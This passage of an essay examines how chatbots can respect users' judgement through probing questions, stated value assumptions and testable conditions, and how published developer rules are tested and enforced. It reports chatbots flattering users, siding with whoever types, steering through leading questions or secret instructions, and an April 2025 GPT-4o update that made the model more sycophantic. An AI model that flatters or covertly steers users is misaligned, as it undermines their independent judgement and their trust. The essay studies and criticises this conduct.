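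The proposed way out relies on good questions, because Koralus argues that a change of mind prompted by one still belongs to the person who made it. Suppose Joan believes that you know something if you believe it, it is true and you have good evidence for it. Someone asks her whether she would know the time if she read it correctly from a clock that, unknown to her, had stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most people say no and revise the definition. If Joan does too, she has found by her own judgement that her old view didn't fit the case, even though the question came from someone else.

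Koralus uses the term "erotetic equilibrium" for a judgement that a person would keep no matter which questions she considered from an appropriate range. An AI system should help her reach such judgements, much as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure that a student considers the main questions on a topic and can answer them, but doesn't try to persuade the student to agree. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but the student may still answer them differently.

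With this design, the chatbot wouldn't have told Joan that her brother was toxic. It might have asked whether he had behaved like this before the argument about the sale, how he would describe the evening, and what she would want him to do if their positions were reversed. She might still have decided to see less of him, but she would more likely have been able to justify the decision when a friend asked about it the next day.

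*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that supports part of the idea. In it, 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically sound. Some got no help, some got an AI system's explanation of what was wrong, and some got the relevant point as a question. Those who got questions were better at spotting the flawed arguments than both other groups, even though the explanations were always correct. However, the experiment only tested questions that have a right answer, and how much Joan owes her brother may not be that kind of question.

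Questions can also manipulate. "How many more times will you let him treat you like this?" is really a claim that he treats you badly. Koralus acknowledges that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and requires the system to aim at the truth. Joan can't check a system's aims, but she could compare the questions it asks her with those it asks when someone types in her brother's side of the quarrel. If each set of questions suggests that the other sibling is the problem, the chatbot is using questions to flatter its users.

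### Answers that people can check

Many people will still want an answer, so it also matters whether they can test the one they get. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes language that gets people to do something from language that helps them understand, and warns about explanations that sound like the second kind but serve only to win approval. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found the same with language models. People were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

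Lumbroso sorts reasons by how much examination they allow. A legible reason is written down where others can read it. A contestable one also states what would overturn it. A verifiable one can be compared with what the system really does. The proposal is that every consequential choice should carry the condition under which it would have gone the other way. Lumbroso has software agents in mind, but a chatbot's advice could have the same form:

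- Facts: "You told me that he shouted at you and that this has happened once."
- Value assumption: "I have given more weight to your peace of mind than to keeping the family together."
- Condition: "If the second matters more to you, I would suggest talking to him first."

Joan may well disagree with the second line, which she couldn't do when the value was hidden in the word "toxic". She can also test the third line by telling the chatbot that family matters more to her and seeing whether its advice changes. If the stated condition is false, the test would show it, but she couldn't run this test on an answer that stated no condition.

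When reasons aren't recorded, a pattern may be visible only to someone with thousands of cases. Lumbroso gives the example of Virginia, where judges had discretion in how they used a risk score in sentencing. They treated defendants with identical scores differently, in a pattern that followed race. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. A chatbot that tends to side with whoever is typing would be equally hard to recognise from one conversation.

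Checking also has limits. When a chatbot makes dozens of claims in one conversation, a link beside each would mostly make the claims look checked. A few sources for the claims the conclusion depends on would be more useful. No source can settle whether a value assumption is right, but Joan is the best judge of whether she shares it.

### Would people put up with it?

Users often want a chatbot's judgment, and Sharma and colleagues found that they tend to approve of conversations that could disempower them. A chatbot that answered every request with a question would be frustrating. It could also be disrespectful, because adults are entitled to decide for themselves which matters to think through.

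Koralus's theory allows for this better than the comparison with a tutor suggests. It requires people to respond when a question comes up that would change their view, but not to go looking for such questions. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. Koralus also gives the example of a fridge. If its owner stocked it with care, she can eat whatever is in front of her and would still endorse her choice on reflection. If it holds only cake and champagne, she would reject the easy choice after a moment's thought. A chatbot could similarly answer most requests directly and ask questions only when the answer depends on the user's own values and a mistake would have serious consequences.

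This reduces the burden without removing it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tend to dislike designs that make them think harder, so a company that uses such designs may lose customers to one that flatters its users. Letting users turn the questions off is fair if the app explains what the questions do and remembers the choice, as the Dutch court required for feeds. But the people who most depend on a chatbot's approval may be the first to turn the questions off.

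### The companies' own rules

Some developers' guidelines for their chatbots call for respecting users' judgement. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. As a test for manipulation, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, and tells them not to flatter users.

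Anthropic's test would catch a secret instruction to favour one side of an argument, like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment. It would probably miss the chatbot's verdict on Joan's brother, where nothing was secret and the chatbot took her side. The rules about balance and flattery are more relevant to her case, but it is harder to say when a chatbot has broken them.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. They split the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and had a language model write 20 test prompts for each. They gave the prompts to 16 models, and other language models judged whether each answer obeyed the statement. For the main result, each company's own model judged the answers of that company's models, on the principle that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules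 when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's models followed the rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored lower than its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting a range of political opinions.

These figures are less exact than they look. Google's rules came from Sparrow, an experimental 2022 chatbot, so they may not match what the company promised for its later products. The judges could be too literal. OpenAI had a rule that models should give only generic safety advice in an emergency, and the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR. The companies have since replaced the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before. The method is still useful because outsiders can run it without the company's help on any model whose maker publishes its rules.

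However, users don't gain a claim against a company when it breaks its own rules. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and blamed the way it had weighted feedback. Users who had acted on the model's flattery could complain, but the specification gave them no right to a correction, an explanation or even a notification. A company can also change its rules at any time to allow behavior that previously broke them.

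Legislators could change this without writing the rules themselves. They could require developers to publish their standards on user autonomy, keep the old versions, let independent testers measure how far the models comply, and tell users when a fault has affected their conversations. Consumer law may already cover some of this, since it generally forbids companies to mislead customers about what they are buying. But a court can enforce a promise only if it can tell when the company has broken it. A promise to "encourage independent thinking" is probably too vague to enforce, while a promise to state the value assumptions behind advice about a user's family would be specific enough for Joan to hold the company to it.
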